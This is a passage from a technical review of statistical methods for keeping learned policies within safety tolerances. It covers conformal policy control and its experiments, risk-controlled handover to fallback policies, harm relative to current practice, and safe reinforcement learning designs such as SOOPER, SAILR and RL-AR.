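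For a setting that changes the loss, the constant $K$ describes how the environment responds, which the user has to assume. For the ratio limit, the corresponding constant is 1 whatever the environment, the reward or the loss, and this is its main theoretical advantage. Prinster and colleagues also prove the theorem for other ways of interpolating between two policies, but then the user has to show that the policy changes smoothly.

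The stability term is still an assumption, and it may not be small. In a typical set of 1,000 records from the three-action example, replacing one harmful record of c with a harmless record of a raises the limit by 56%, from 3.6 to 5.6. Replacing a harmless record of b or c with a harmless record of a changes the limit by about 4%. Weighting each change by how often the limited policy produces such a record gives an $\varepsilon$ of roughly 0.08, so the theorem guarantees an expected loss of at most about 17%. With 10,000 records, $\varepsilon$ is roughly 0.01 and the bound is about 11%, but with 100 records the bound is too loose to be useful.

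With 1,000 records, the true expected loss in the example is close to 10%, so in this case the bound is loose and the method works. In a real application, nobody knows the true value. A user can estimate $\varepsilon$ by exchanging records and repeating the search, but the estimate has no guarantee.

### What an average guarantee allows

A policy that someone has actually deployed can have a risk well above the tolerance even if the guarantee holds exactly. Suppose a set of 100 records contains 90 instances of a, 8 of b and 2 of c, and the only violation outside c comes from an instance of a. Each instance of c does harm half the time, which leaves three possible outcomes:

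| Harmful instances of c | Chance | Calibrated limit | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 8.4 | 12.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.99 | 6.3% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.47 | 4.4% |

The average risk is 7.3%, but one user in four deploys a policy whose risk exceeds 10%, with no sign that anything is wrong. More records reduce the spread only gradually. A set of 1,000 records contains 10 harmful instances of c on average. If it contains only 7, the limit rises to about 8 and the true risk to about 12%. More than a fifth of such sets contain 7 or fewer.

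Aldirawi and colleagues measured this effect in an object-detection task with a target loss of 33%. One rule they tested, essentially Prinster and colleagues' reversed search, had an average loss close to the target, but its measured loss exceeded the target in about 48% of 3,000 random splits. Part of this variation comes from measuring the loss on only 800 test images per split. When they subtracted their correction from the target, the share fell to about 1%. However, the safest setting did not appear to meet the lowered target, so the formal guarantee did not apply.

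High-probability methods, such as the Seldonian algorithms of the previous section, bound the risk of the policy that a particular run produces, except with a small probability, but they need more data than conformal calibration. Suppose the user in the three-action example fixed a limit in advance and tested it with the Hoeffding bound at 95% confidence. With an average set of 1,000 records, the highest limit that could pass would be 0.22, for a reward of 1.22. With 10,000 records it would be 0.65. Conformal calibration allows limits of 3.6 and 5.3 for the same numbers of records. Tighter bounds would narrow the gap, but the margin for a high-probability guarantee shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records, while the worst-case record's share shrinks in proportion to one over the number itself. In all of Angelopoulos's experiments that included a high-probability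 method, that method was more cautious than conformal calibration.

Neither guarantee implies the other. An average guarantee of 10% allows a method that produces a harmless policy nine times out of ten and a policy that always does harm the tenth time. A guarantee that the risk is at most 10% with 95% confidence allows an expected loss of up to 14.5%, since the remaining 5% of policies may do harm every time. A user can convert an average guarantee into a high-probability one, but to be 95% sure of a risk below 10% from the average guarantee alone, the user would have to set the tolerance at 0.5%, which even the reference policy in the example does not meet.

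Prinster and colleagues accept that their guarantee is weaker for any single deployment. They argue that an average is the natural standard for deciding whether a policy is safe to use across a population, and that stronger guarantees need further assumptions or more conservative limits. They also stress that a Seldonian algorithm certifies its own solution or returns none, while in practice conformal policy control can take an unsafe policy that someone else trained and make it safe enough to deploy.

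This argument is convincing for a company that calibrates hundreds of policies a year and cares about the total number of false answers, but less so for a hospital that calibrates one policy and keeps it for five years. The hospital can allow for an unlucky calibration set by calibrating to a lower tolerance than it is willing to accept, or by testing the calibrated policy on another set of records before deployment.

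The guarantee also averages over contexts, so, as Prinster and colleagues acknowledge, it is less informative about whether a particular action is safe in a particular context. One remedy is to calibrate a separate limit for each group of people that matters, if the user can name those groups. In the example, a group that supplies 100 of the 1,000 records would then get a limit of about 0.85 instead of 3.6, if its members face the same harms as everyone else. Angelopoulos obtained approximate guarantees for several overlapping groups at once in a related problem, correcting the average error of reoffending predictions across groups defined by race and sex. Those guarantees are also looser for rarer groups.

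One loss of 1 adds as much to an average as ten losses of 0.1. A user who is more worried about severe outcomes can instead control the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends conformal risk control to this tail risk, but only for exchangeable cases and losses that never rise with more caution, conditions that policy control does not meet.

### Where practice departs from the theorem

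The theorem assumes the true largest weight, but the algorithm uses the largest weight in a sample of candidates. Suppose the optimised policy takes some action once in 10,000 decisions and the reference policy takes it once in a million. A sample of 1,000 candidates misses this action 90% of the time, although its ratio of 100 may be the highest. The error matters most when there are few records. At $\beta=3$ in the example, the worst-case record adds 6.4 percentage points to the estimate with 100 records but 0.7 points with 1,000.

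In the first round, users can avoid this error by replacing the sampled maximum with $\beta/\psi$, which no action's weight under the limited policy can exceed. This makes the search more cautious if no action's weight reaches that bound.

The normaliser $\psi$ is also an estimate. The published algorithm computes a single value for all contexts, but the limited policy rescales its probabilities separately in each context. If the two policies overlap by 50% for common questions and by 5% for rare ones, the same limit allows a ratio ten times as large for the rare questions. An average normaliser would not show this difference, so a user whose contexts differ this much should estimate $\psi$ for each recorded context.

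The theorem also requires each policy to give some probability to every action that the other may take. If the optimised policy never takes one of the reference policy's actions, no positive limit recovers the reference policy. Prinster and colleagues suggest mixing a small share of the reference policy into the optimised one. With a share of 1%, no ratio can fall below 0.01, so the search for a limit can start at that value.

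Finally, when nobody can compute the policies' probabilities, as with a model that returns only text, Prinster and colleagues suggest that users could estimate the ratios from samples. They note that such estimates are difficult when there are very many possible actions, and that errors in them invalidate the guarantee. For a fixed setting, Aldirawi and colleagues show that the error in the estimated risk is at most $B$ times the average error in the weights. With a maximum loss of 1, weights that are wrong by 0.1 on average can shift the estimated risk by up to 10 percentage points, which is the whole tolerance in the example.

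## What the experiments with conformal policy control found

Prinster and colleagues ran four experiments. Three let a new policy act under a calibrated ratio limit. The fourth, the medical experiment, had no new policy and tested only the reversed search, which sets the threshold of a filter.

| Experiment | Reference policy | Optimised policy | Loss | Tolerance | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
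| Medical answers | none | none | share of remaining claims that are false | 0.5% to 10% | two other ways to set the filter |
| Choosing data to label | slight preference for typical records | strong preference for uncertain records | 1 if the record is infeasible | 20% | no control |
| Designing sequences | small language model trained on improvements | the same model after further training | 1 if the sequence is infeasible | several | no control |
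| Bayesian optimisation | random points in a mostly safe area | an existing optimiser | 1 if the point is infeasible | 40% | the optimiser alone |

An infeasible action is one that breaks the constraint.

### Filtering medical answers

The medical experiment uses MedLFQA, a collection of about 4,850 health questions with reference answers from people or language models. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered each question, and GPT-4o split its answers into separate claims. GPT-3.5-Turbo then judged whether the reference answer supported each claim. The filter removes every claim whose confidence score is below a threshold. In the main test, the score is a language model's rating of its own confidence.

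The loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. An empty answer has a loss of 0, so a filter could meet any target by removing everything. Prinster and colleagues therefore also measured recall, the share of true claims that the filter keeps.

They calibrated the threshold on 70% of the questions, tested it on the rest and averaged the results over 25 random splits. At all 20 targets between 0.5% and 10%, the reversed search kept the average share of false claims at or below the target. Its recall always matched or exceeded that of the two other methods, and was often much higher. One of these, Learn Then Test, runs a statistical test on each threshold and gives a high-probability guarantee, which requires more caution. The other is the stricter rule that Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed for losses that can increase as the threshold becomes more cautious.

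This is useful evidence because the search worked even though the loss isn't smooth enough for the theorem to apply. The search also had about 3,400 calibration answers, enough that the imaginary worst-case record adds only 0.03 percentage points to the estimate.

The medical comparison did not include the original conformal rule applied to the unaltered loss. On artificial losses, that rule exceeded its targets, while the reversed search met them. But Angelopoulos found that the original rule needed only tiny corrections in two real tasks, so it might have done nearly as well as the reversed search on the medical answers.

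A 5% target here is also weaker than a 5% limit on the share of answers that contain a false claim. If every answer has 20 claims and one of them is false, the loss is 5%, even though every answer contains an error. Earlier work on the same data limited the chance that an answer contains any false claim.

The results also depend on GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments. If it missed three in ten false claims and made no other errors, a measured rate of 5% would mean a true rate of about 7%.

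### Choosing which data to label

In active learning, a model chooses which examples to have labelled, so that it learns more from each label. Prinster and colleagues used three datasets: 8,192 records of a robot arm's movements, 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, and 33,005 records from a US survey of medical spending. The model picked one record per round for ten rounds to reduce its prediction error on a separate test set.

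None of these datasets comes with a safety constraint, so the researchers created one. They ranked the records by how closely each one follows the main pattern in which the features vary together (the first principal component). Records low in the ranking were unlikely to be feasible. A record in the middle had a 50% chance of being feasible, and one at the 70th percentile had an 88% chance. About half of all records were infeasible.

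The optimised policy is more likely to choose records about which the prediction model is uncertain. It is about 22,000 times as likely to choose the most uncertain record as the least uncertain one. Uncertain records tend to be unusual, and unusual records tend to be infeasible, so the policy steers towards violations even though it wasn't optimised to cause them.

With a tolerance of 20%, conformal policy control kept the risk of infeasible choices at the target, and the prediction error still fell on all three datasets. In some cases it fell further than under the uncontrolled policy.

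The agent began with 48 labelled records, about ten of them for calibration. With so few calibration records, even the reference policy passes the check only if at most one of them is infeasible.

The published settings also raise a doubt about whether the reference policy meets the 20% tolerance, as the method requires. They make its most favoured record only about 2.7 times as likely as its least favoured one. With half the records infeasible, the policy would pick an infeasible one $1/(1+2.7)=27\%$ of the time, even if every infeasible record had the lowest probability and every feasible record the highest. Either the experiment used a stronger preference than the appendix lists, or it ran outside the theorem's assumptions.

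### Designing sequences

The third experiment is closest to the use that Prinster and colleagues have in mind, which is designing proteins and other biological molecules. It uses an Ehrlich function, an artificial puzzle that imitates the problem of improving an antibody. A solution is a sequence of 32 symbols from an alphabet of 32, which allows about $10^{48}$ sequences. Its score depends on how completely it contains four hidden four-symbol patterns. Certain symbols may not follow each other, and a sequence that breaks this rule is infeasible and scores minus infinity. This mimics a protein that a laboratory can't produce and therefore can't measure.

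To build the reference policy, the researchers first generated about 100,000 scored sequences with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates sequences and keeps the better ones. They then paired sequences with close variants that scored higher, and trained a language model with 14 million parameters to produce the higher-scoring sequence in each pair from the lower-scoring one.

They then improved the model over 20 rounds with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two outputs. They chose DPO as a hard test because earlier work had found that it produces many infeasible sequences.

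Without control, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. DPO has a built-in penalty for departing from a reference model, similar to the KL penalties discussed earlier, but that penalty did not prevent the rise at the one strength used here. With conformal policy control, the user could set the infeasibility rate by choosing the tolerance, and the scores still improved over the rounds.

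### Bayesian optimisation

The fourth experiment used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the points tried so far and uses it to choose the next one. The agent searched for the best feasible point of the Townsend function, an artificial function of two variables, without knowing in advance which points were feasible. The reference policy drew random points from a bell-shaped distribution that lay mostly inside the feasible region but away from the best point.

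The existing optimiser uses a classifier that predicts whether a point is feasible to help it avoid breaking the constraint, but it has no setting for risk tolerance. Prinster and colleagues instead varied its temperature, which controls how randomly it picks among promising points. At temperatures of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the optimiser on its own broke the constraint in more than 40% of its choices. Lower temperatures seemed to reduce violations slightly in the early rounds, but a user would have to try different values to find an acceptable one, if one exists.

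Adding conformal policy control to the same optimiser brought the violation rate well below 40% at all three temperatures. The reward was about the same or slightly better.

This supports the claim that a user can state a tolerance instead of tuning a setting by trial and error. It is weaker evidence about whether the method beats other safety methods, because temperature isn't meant to control safety and the comparison did not include optimisers designed to avoid unsafe points altogether. A violation rate well below the tolerance also means that the method left some of the permitted risk unused, which may have reduced the reward.

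### When controlling risk improves performance

In all three experiments with an acting policy, control sometimes led to better results than no control. Prinster and colleagues attribute this to the controlled agent wasting fewer evaluations on infeasible actions.

Suppose a laboratory can run 100 tests. If 80% of the proposed sequences are infeasible, only 20 tests produce a measurement. If control reduces the infeasible share to 60%, 40 tests do. If a failed test scores zero, the controlled policy has the higher average score as long as its feasible proposals score, on average, more than half as high as the uncontrolled policy's. Rejected candidates require computing time but no laboratory work.

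Stricter control does not always increase this benefit. At a tolerance of 5%, at least 95 of the 100 tests would produce a measurement on average, but the sequences might differ little from those the reference policy proposes. In the sequence experiment, the controlled policies did only slightly better, and only at tolerances above 60%, which Prinster and colleagues call "moderate risk control". A laboratory that screens cheap candidates might accept such a failure rate, but a hospital could not use a model that gives false answers 60% of the time.

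The benefit also depends on harmful actions being useless to the agent, so that avoiding them improves reward as well as safety. All three experiments were set up that way. An infeasible sequence gets the worst possible score. In the active-learning experiment, the researchers gave infeasible records noisier labels, so the agent learned less from them.

Many real constraints exist because the harmful action brings a higher reward. A confident false answer may please a user more than an honest "I don't know", and a driverless car may arrive sooner if it takes a risk. In the earlier three-action example, action c has the highest reward and causes the most harm, so tightening the limit always lowers the reward.

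Wasted evaluations may not fully explain the controlled policy's advantage, even in these experiments. Staying close to the reference policy also protects an agent from its own mistaken estimates, since a policy that trains on its own output can drift towards actions whose value it overrates. To separate the two effects, one could give the uncontrolled policy extra tests until it had as many feasible results as the controlled one. If it then caught up, waste would explain the difference. Prinster and colleagues did not run this comparison, and they describe wasted evaluations as a likely or possible explanation.

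### Conditions the experiments did not cover

The lowest reported tolerance for an acting policy was 20%, and much stricter tolerances need far more data. At a tolerance of 0.1%, if there are fewer than 999 calibration records, the worst-case record alone rules out any change of policy, even if none of the calibration records contains a violation. If the new policy may take some actions 7.5 times as often as the reference policy, the minimum rises to about 7,500 records. The active-learning setup would not have shown this difficulty well at lower tolerances, because it ties the share of infeasible records to the tolerance. At 10%, only about a quarter of the records would have been infeasible instead of half.

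No experiment put anyone at risk, because the medical experiment used recorded answers and the constraints in the other three were artificial. In the experiments, the agent learned immediately and without error whether an action had broken the constraint. A company that deploys a medical model may learn about a false answer weeks later or never, and its calibration data would then understate the risk.

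The sequence experiment used a tiny language model whose outputs were 32 symbols long. A medical assistant's answer can be hundreds of words long, and at that length the importance weights might vary so much that the calibrated limit allows hardly any change. It is therefore unclear whether the method remains useful for large models.

The agents acted over many rounds, but each action was self-contained, so none could put them in a dangerous state from which they had to recover, as a helicopter might have to. Wendl and colleagues, by contrast, tested their fallback method on real hardware as well as in simulation.

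The results are averages over repeated runs, so they are a poor guide to how a single deployment would go. In the medical experiment, the error bands show the standard error over 25 splits, so the standard deviation across individual splits was five times as large.

Prinster and colleagues have published their code. ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), a public effort to check papers from the conference where theirs appeared, ran from 15 July to 2 August 2026. It invited volunteers to have coding agents repeat the experiments in a paper of their choice and publish the results, including failures. As of early December 2026, no independent replication or practical application of conformal policy control appears to be widely known.

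## Handing decisions back to the safe policy during operation

The limited policy blends old and new behaviour in every decision. An agent can instead follow the new policy unmodified and switch to the reference policy only when a test predicts too much risk. This keeps more of the new behaviour, but safety then depends on how well the test predicts risk and how well the reference policy handles the situations passed to it.

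### Switching where it reduces risk most

Suppose a new medical model makes false claims in 7.6% of its answers, and the tolerance is 5%. The reference model gives less complete answers but makes fewer false claims on every kind of question:

| Kind of question | Share of questions | New model's risk | Reference model's risk | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common ailments | 60% | 2% | 1% | 1 |
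| Drug interactions | 30% | 8% | 3% | 5 |
| Rare diseases | 10% | 40% | 10% | 30 |

To bring the risk down to 5%, the system would have to send 51% of all questions to the reference model if it chose them at random, but 8.7% would be enough if it sent only questions about rare diseases.

Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, prove that the best strategy is to hand over the cases with the largest reduction first. They have in mind an institution that wants to keep its existing policy and override it as rarely as possible. The same mathematics applies when the new policy is the one to override and the reference policy is the fallback. Let $g(a,x)$ be the probability that action $a$ breaks the constraint in context $x$. For policies that always choose the same action in the same context, the benefit of handing over is

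$$\Delta(x)=g(\pi_t(x),x)-g(\pi_0(x),x),$$

and the combined policy hands over whenever $\Delta(x)$ is at least some threshold $\tau$. Each handover costs one departure from the new policy, so taking the largest benefits first achieves the necessary reduction with the fewest departures.

Nobody knows $g$ in practice, so the algorithm estimates it from training data and uses separate calibration data to set the threshold. For each candidate threshold, it counts the calibration cases $V(\tau)$ in which the combined policy would break the constraint. It then picks the highest threshold, and so the fewest handovers, for which

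$$\frac{V(\tau)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha .$$

This is the condition from conformal risk control, with each violation counted as a loss of 1. The threshold then stays fixed during operation, whereas some other filters keep adjusting theirs.

For this calculation, the developers must know how each calibration case would have turned out under each policy, so the reference policy's records aren't enough. With language models, they can have both models answer the same questions and check all the answers, but in a drug trial they can't see how the same patient would have done both with and without the drug.

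The guarantee is exact if the fallback never breaks the constraint, for example when the fallback is to decline to answer and declining counts as harmless. More handovers can then only remove violations, so the proof of conformal risk control applies. The expected risk is at most $\alpha$ as long as the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. If there are too few calibration cases for any threshold to pass, the algorithm hands every decision to the fallback.

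A fallback that sometimes fails can turn a success into a failure, so more handovers may raise the risk. For such fallbacks, Joshi and colleagues prove that with enough calibration cases the expected risk is at most

$$\alpha+C\,\frac{\log(n+1)}{n+1}.$$

The fraction $\log n/n$ is 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 0.09 for 10,000, but the constant $C$ depends on the data distribution, which the user doesn't know. The proof shows that removing one case moves the threshold in the ranking of cases by a number of places that, on average, grows only like $\log n$. Only the cases in those places can have a different result, so the effect on an average over $n+1$ cases is of order $\log n/n$.

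This works only if the cases are independent, the new policy's risk is above the tolerance, and the fallback's risk is below it. The estimated benefits must also be informative, meaning that cases with a given positive estimate do benefit on average, by an amount that doesn't shrink too quickly as the estimate approaches zero. Otherwise the algorithm could pick a threshold that passes only by luck, as the original conformal rule can when more caution may raise the loss.

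Joshi and colleagues tested the algorithm on chest X-rays, where a policy had to choose between no action, antibiotics, quarantine and further tests. The loss ranged from 0 to 10, depending on the true diagnosis. Further tests never had a loss above 6, so they were a perfectly safe fallback when only losses of 7 or more counted as violations. The original policy's violation rate was 4%. To meet a tolerance of 2%, the algorithm sent 6% of patients for further tests. This raised the average loss from 0.53 to 0.63, compared with 3.42 for testing everyone.

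When losses of 4 or more counted as violations, no action was safe for every diagnosis. The original policy then committed violations in 18% of decisions, and the fallback, which chose the action with the lowest estimated risk, did so in 6%. The algorithm met a 10% tolerance by overriding 9% of decisions, while random switching had to override 22%.

In another experiment, a small language model answered multiple-choice questions and could pass them to a model eight times as large that reasoned at length before answering. The larger model was wrong 23.4% of the time. To reach an error rate of 30%, the algorithm passed 48% of the questions to the larger model, against 63% for random switching, and used 19% less computation. The true reduction is probably somewhat smaller, because the algorithm uses internal activations of both models to decide which questions to pass, but the formula for computation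 includes only the model that answers. Joshi and colleagues did not check whether the conditions of their theorem held in this experiment.

The third experiment used synthetic data, for which the researchers could compute the best possible rule. As in the other two, targeted switching preserved more of the original policy's decisions than random switching did.

### Avoiding harm relative to current practice

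A treatment can improve the average outcome and still hurt many people. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) gives the example of a treatment that benefits 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. Its method switches people from current practice to the new treatment only when the new treatment is unlikely to harm them.

Each person has two potential outcomes, $Y(1)$ with the treatment and $Y(0)$ under current practice, and each is either good (1) or bad (0). A policy $\pi$ harms a person if its decision leads to a bad outcome where current practice would have led to a good one. The requirement is

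$$\Pr\big(Y(\pi(X))<Y(0)\big)\le\alpha .$$

Keeping to current practice never counts as harm, so current practice is the reference policy however often it fails. Unlike a comparison of averages, this standard doesn't let gains for some people offset losses for others.

Nobody can observe this kind of harm directly, because each person either gets the treatment or doesn't. Suppose a randomised trial finds good outcomes in 50% of untreated people and 70% of treated people. The treatment may have helped 20% of people and harmed nobody, or it may have helped 50% and harmed 30%. Both possibilities produce the same trial results, so a larger trial would not distinguish them.

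The trial does put an upper limit on the harm rate. Anyone harmed by the treatment has a bad outcome with it, so the rate is at most 30%. They also have a good outcome without it, so the rate is at most 50%. Jin and Egami therefore treat every record of a bad outcome with treatment, or a good outcome without it, as a possible case of harm. For each type of person, they calibrate on the group, treated or untreated, that they predict will give the lower limit. In the example, this is the treated group.

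They then rank people by predicted benefit relative to predicted possible harm. For a new person, they compute

$$p=\frac{1+\text{possible cases of harm ranked at least as high as this person}}{1+\text{all calibration records}}$$

and recommend the treatment if $p\le\alpha$. This p-value estimates what share of the population the policy might harm if it treated everyone ranked at least as high as the new person. With 199 calibration records and a limit of 2.5%, the policy treats a person if at most four possible cases of harm rank as high, since $5/200=2.5\%$.

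When the records come from a randomised trial and new people come from the same population, the guarantee holds for any number of records, even if the predictions are poor. Poor predictions only make the policy less useful. For records from ordinary practice, the guarantee holds approximately in large samples if the researchers have correctly modelled either who received the treatment or how outcomes depend on it.

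Jin and Egami applied the method to an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. People in the control group had a neutral conversation with it instead. Jin and Egami counted an outcome as good if the person's belief score afterwards was below 50. The intervention harmed a person if it left the score at 50 or above when a neutral conversation would have left it lower. They set the limit at 2.5% and tested the policies on 667 people:

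| Policy | People treated | Estimated limit on harm | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.92% | 27.4% |
| Best average outcome within the limit | 605 | 2.47% | 25.4% |
| Most people treated within the limit | 615 | 2.07% | 25.0% |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |

Compared with treating everyone, the policy aimed at the best average outcome led to about 13 fewer good outcomes and about 10 fewer possible cases of harm. Both differences are small relative to the statistical error. The estimated harm rate of 2.47% has a standard error of 0.94 percentage points, so this test alone can't confirm that the true rate is below the limit.

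The limit applies to the whole population, including people the policy doesn't treat. A policy that treated only 5% of people could harm half of those it treated and still meet a 2.5% limit. Protecting the people who receive a treatment also requires checking the harm rate among them.

### Why an episode needs a different test

These tests suit decisions that don't affect later ones. When a system moves through a series of states, handing control to the reference policy is useful only if that policy can still prevent harm when starting from the state in which it takes over.

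In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the system until it nears the edge of the region from which a simple, well-tested controller can recover. The simple controller then takes over. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied a related idea, shielding, to reinforcement learning. A shield uses a formal safety rule and a model of the environment to block or replace actions that could lead to breaking the rule. Other methods plan several steps ahead and keep a backup policy that can bring the system back to safety. Wendl and colleagues note that these planning methods don't guarantee that the agent will eventually perform optimally. They also mention a method that requires an emergency stop in any state, which a wheeled robot may have but a helicopter does not.

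Checking that the current state and the next one are safe isn't enough. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall 45 metres away, and its reference policy is to brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs $20^2/(2\times5)=40$ metres to stop. If it continues at this speed for another half second, it will be undamaged and 35 metres from the wall, but a crash will be unavoidable, so the agent has to start braking now.

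The test should therefore allow an action only if the reference policy could still recover afterwards. If the system starts in a recoverable state, every permitted action then leads to another, so the reference policy can always take over in time. More frequent tests can let the new policy keep control for longer. If the car checked every tenth of a second, it could safely continue for another two checks before braking.

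The agent must also allow for uncertainty. If worn brakes slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 metres to stop, so braking with 45 metres left is too late.

### SOOPER: handing over before the budget runs out

Wendl and colleagues' method, called SOOPER, applies this test to a cost budget for a whole episode. Before each action, the agent takes these steps:

1. It adds up the cost of the episode so far.
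2. It forecasts the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the reference policy for the rest of the episode, with an allowance for uncertainty.
3. If the sum is below the budget $d$, it takes the action. Otherwise it hands over to the reference policy, which the safety proof assumes stays in control until the episode ends.

In symbols, the agent may take action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ if

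$$\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k c(s_k,a_k)+\gamma^t\,\bar Q(s_t,a_t)<d .$$

The forecast $\bar Q$ comes from a model of the environment that the agent learns from experience. Ideally, $\bar Q$ would be the highest cost under any model that fits the data, but that maximum is intractable to compute. SOOPER instead uses the best single model and adds a penalty to the cost of each step, equal to a weight $\lambda$ times the uncertainty in the model's prediction of what happens next. In the experiments, the agent trains several neural networks and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions differ.

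Suppose a delivery robot has a damage budget of 1 for each trip. Ignoring discounting, a trip might go like this:

| Step | Cost so far | Forecast without penalty | Uncertainty penalty | Sum | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | new policy |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | new policy |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | new policy |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 | reference policy |

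At step 4, the reference policy can still finish the trip within budget because the forecast tested at step 3 allowed 0.6 for the proposed action and everything the reference policy would do afterwards. The action used 0.1, which leaves 0.5 for the rest of the trip, and the forecast total for the whole trip is 0.9.

As the robot gathers data, the uncertainty penalty shrinks. If the penalty at step 4 falls from 0.3 to 0.1 on a later trip, the sum is 0.9 and the new policy can continue. This lets the robot gradually reach places that the reference policy would have avoided.

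#### Learning to avoid handovers

Between real episodes, the agent practises in its learned model, where mistakes do no damage. A simulated episode ends as soon as the real agent would have to hand over to the reference policy. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the reference policy would have earned from that point. For example, if a route earns 3 before a handover and the estimate is 5, the route scores 8, so the agent will prefer a route that earns 10 without a handover.

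Because the handover already accounts for safety, the agent can use ordinary reinforcement learning for this practice. It also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, which encourages it to gather data that will later shrink the penalty. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings in two tasks, the agent got no signal that it was triggering handovers and continued to incur high costs.

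#### What the theorems assume

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected discounted cost stays within budget in every episode. They assume that:

- random disturbances are independent and follow a normal distribution;
- the next state, the reward and the cost change smoothly with the state and action, at rates no higher than known limits;
- the true environment belongs to a certain class of functions, with a known bound on its complexity;
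- the agent's confidence bounds contain the true environment;
- from the starting states, the reference policy stays within budget under every model that is plausible at the outset.

The guarantee covers the expected cost, so an unlucky episode may exceed the budget. If the action at step 3 in the example had unexpectedly cost 0.5, the reference policy might have had too little of the budget left to finish the trip. Wendl and colleagues do not limit the probability of entering particular states and leave that to future work.

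Under a further theorem, the total shortfall in reward against the best safe policy over $N$ episodes grows at most like $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much the agent can still learn about the environment. The average shortfall per episode therefore approaches zero if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than the seventh root of $N$. This condition holds for very smooth environments but may fail for rougher ones. Several earlier methods guarantee only a good final policy and allow arbitrarily poor performance during learning.

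The theorem's uncertainty penalty is also very conservative. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a state described by four numbers, just two of the factors in $\lambda$ multiply to almost 300. In the experiments, the researchers chose the weight themselves. Raising it kept costs within budget more consistently but reduced reward.

#### Results in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues first trained cautious reference policies in simulators that differed from the test environment, for example in the length of a pole or the strength of a motor. SOOPER then continued learning in the test environment. In all five tasks, it stayed within budget throughout learning and matched or beat the reward of every competing algorithm that also stayed within budget. The results come from five runs per task. Each cost estimate averages 128 episodes, so individual episodes may still have gone over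 budget.

SOOPER also stayed within budget when the reference policy came from 2 million recorded steps instead of a simulator, and when the agent saw only small greyscale images. In another test, the researchers added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1. SOOPER still stayed within budget, even though the reference policies had been trained without these disturbances and the disturbances broke the theorem's assumption about noise.

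The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The agent chose an action 60 times a second and had to cope with delays in steering and position measurements. Hitting a tyre at high speed used more of the safety budget than touching it gently. In five runs, SOOPER earned roughly twice the reference policy's reward by the end of training and stayed within the budget throughout. In a repeat of the test, SOOPER also safely improved on a reference policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving.

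A reference policy that can do the task is more useful than one that only stops. In a navigation task with the goal's radius halved, SOOPER learned faster than an agent whose fallback was to brake. Both agents started from the same trained policy and stayed safe. Agents that had to learn the task from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes, even with a safe fallback.

### Two earlier designs

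SOOPER's practice episodes resemble those of SAILR, an earlier method from *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021). SAILR estimates how much more risk an action carries than the backup policy's own choice, assuming that the backup policy takes over afterwards. If the extra risk exceeds a threshold, the backup policy intervenes. The agent trains with ordinary reinforcement learning on a modified task that includes these interventions. A nearly optimal policy for that task is also approximately safe to use without interventions.

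SAILR judges each action separately, so small extra costs can add up. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that exceeds the backup policy's cost by 0.01 at every step can add 1 over an episode. SOOPER subtracts the cost already incurred from the agent's budget, so the agent has more freedom early in an episode, while little cost has accumulated, and less after a high-cost mistake. With SAILR, the designer must also choose the penalty for an intervention, whereas SOOPER derives the value of a handover from the reference policy's expected reward.

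*Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, 2024) proposes RL-AR, which mixes actions instead of switching between policies. A safe controller proposes an action by planning several steps ahead in an estimated model of the system, and a learning agent proposes another. RL-AR applies a weighted average of the two, with a weight that depends on the state. For example, if the safe controller proposes 2 units of insulin, the learning agent proposes 6 and the safe controller has a weight of 0.9, the patient receives 2.4 units.

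The safe controller's weight starts close to 1 everywhere and falls in states where the agent has learned that its own actions lead to better results. Tian and colleagues tested RL-AR in simulation on two blood-sugar control tasks, a chemical reactor and a pole balanced on a cart. RL-AR had no failures on any task in the first 100 training episodes, while a standard learning algorithm failed in 19 to 99 of them, depending on the task. The safe controller alone also had no failures, but RL-AR improved on its performance. In the simpler blood-sugar task, RL-AR's final policy scored −1.37 and the safe controller scored −4.55, where higher is better.

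Averaging two safe actions can produce an unsafe one. If one policy steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the average steers straight into it. RL-AR also chooses its weights to increase reward, and its theorems don't bound the probability of failure. A switch avoids the averaging problem because the system always takes an action that one of the policies proposed.

### How a handover can fail

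The forecast that triggers a handover often comes from the same model that the reference policy uses, so an error in that model can make both fail. Tian and colleagues simulated diabetes patients who differed from the safe controller's model. RL-AR tolerated moderate differences. It failed only when two of the patient's parameters were both at or below three-eighths of their assumed values, but in the worst cases all of the first 100 episodes failed. The safe controller caused all of these failures, so giving it more weight would not have helped. The agent recovered only after it learned to correct the controller's actions.

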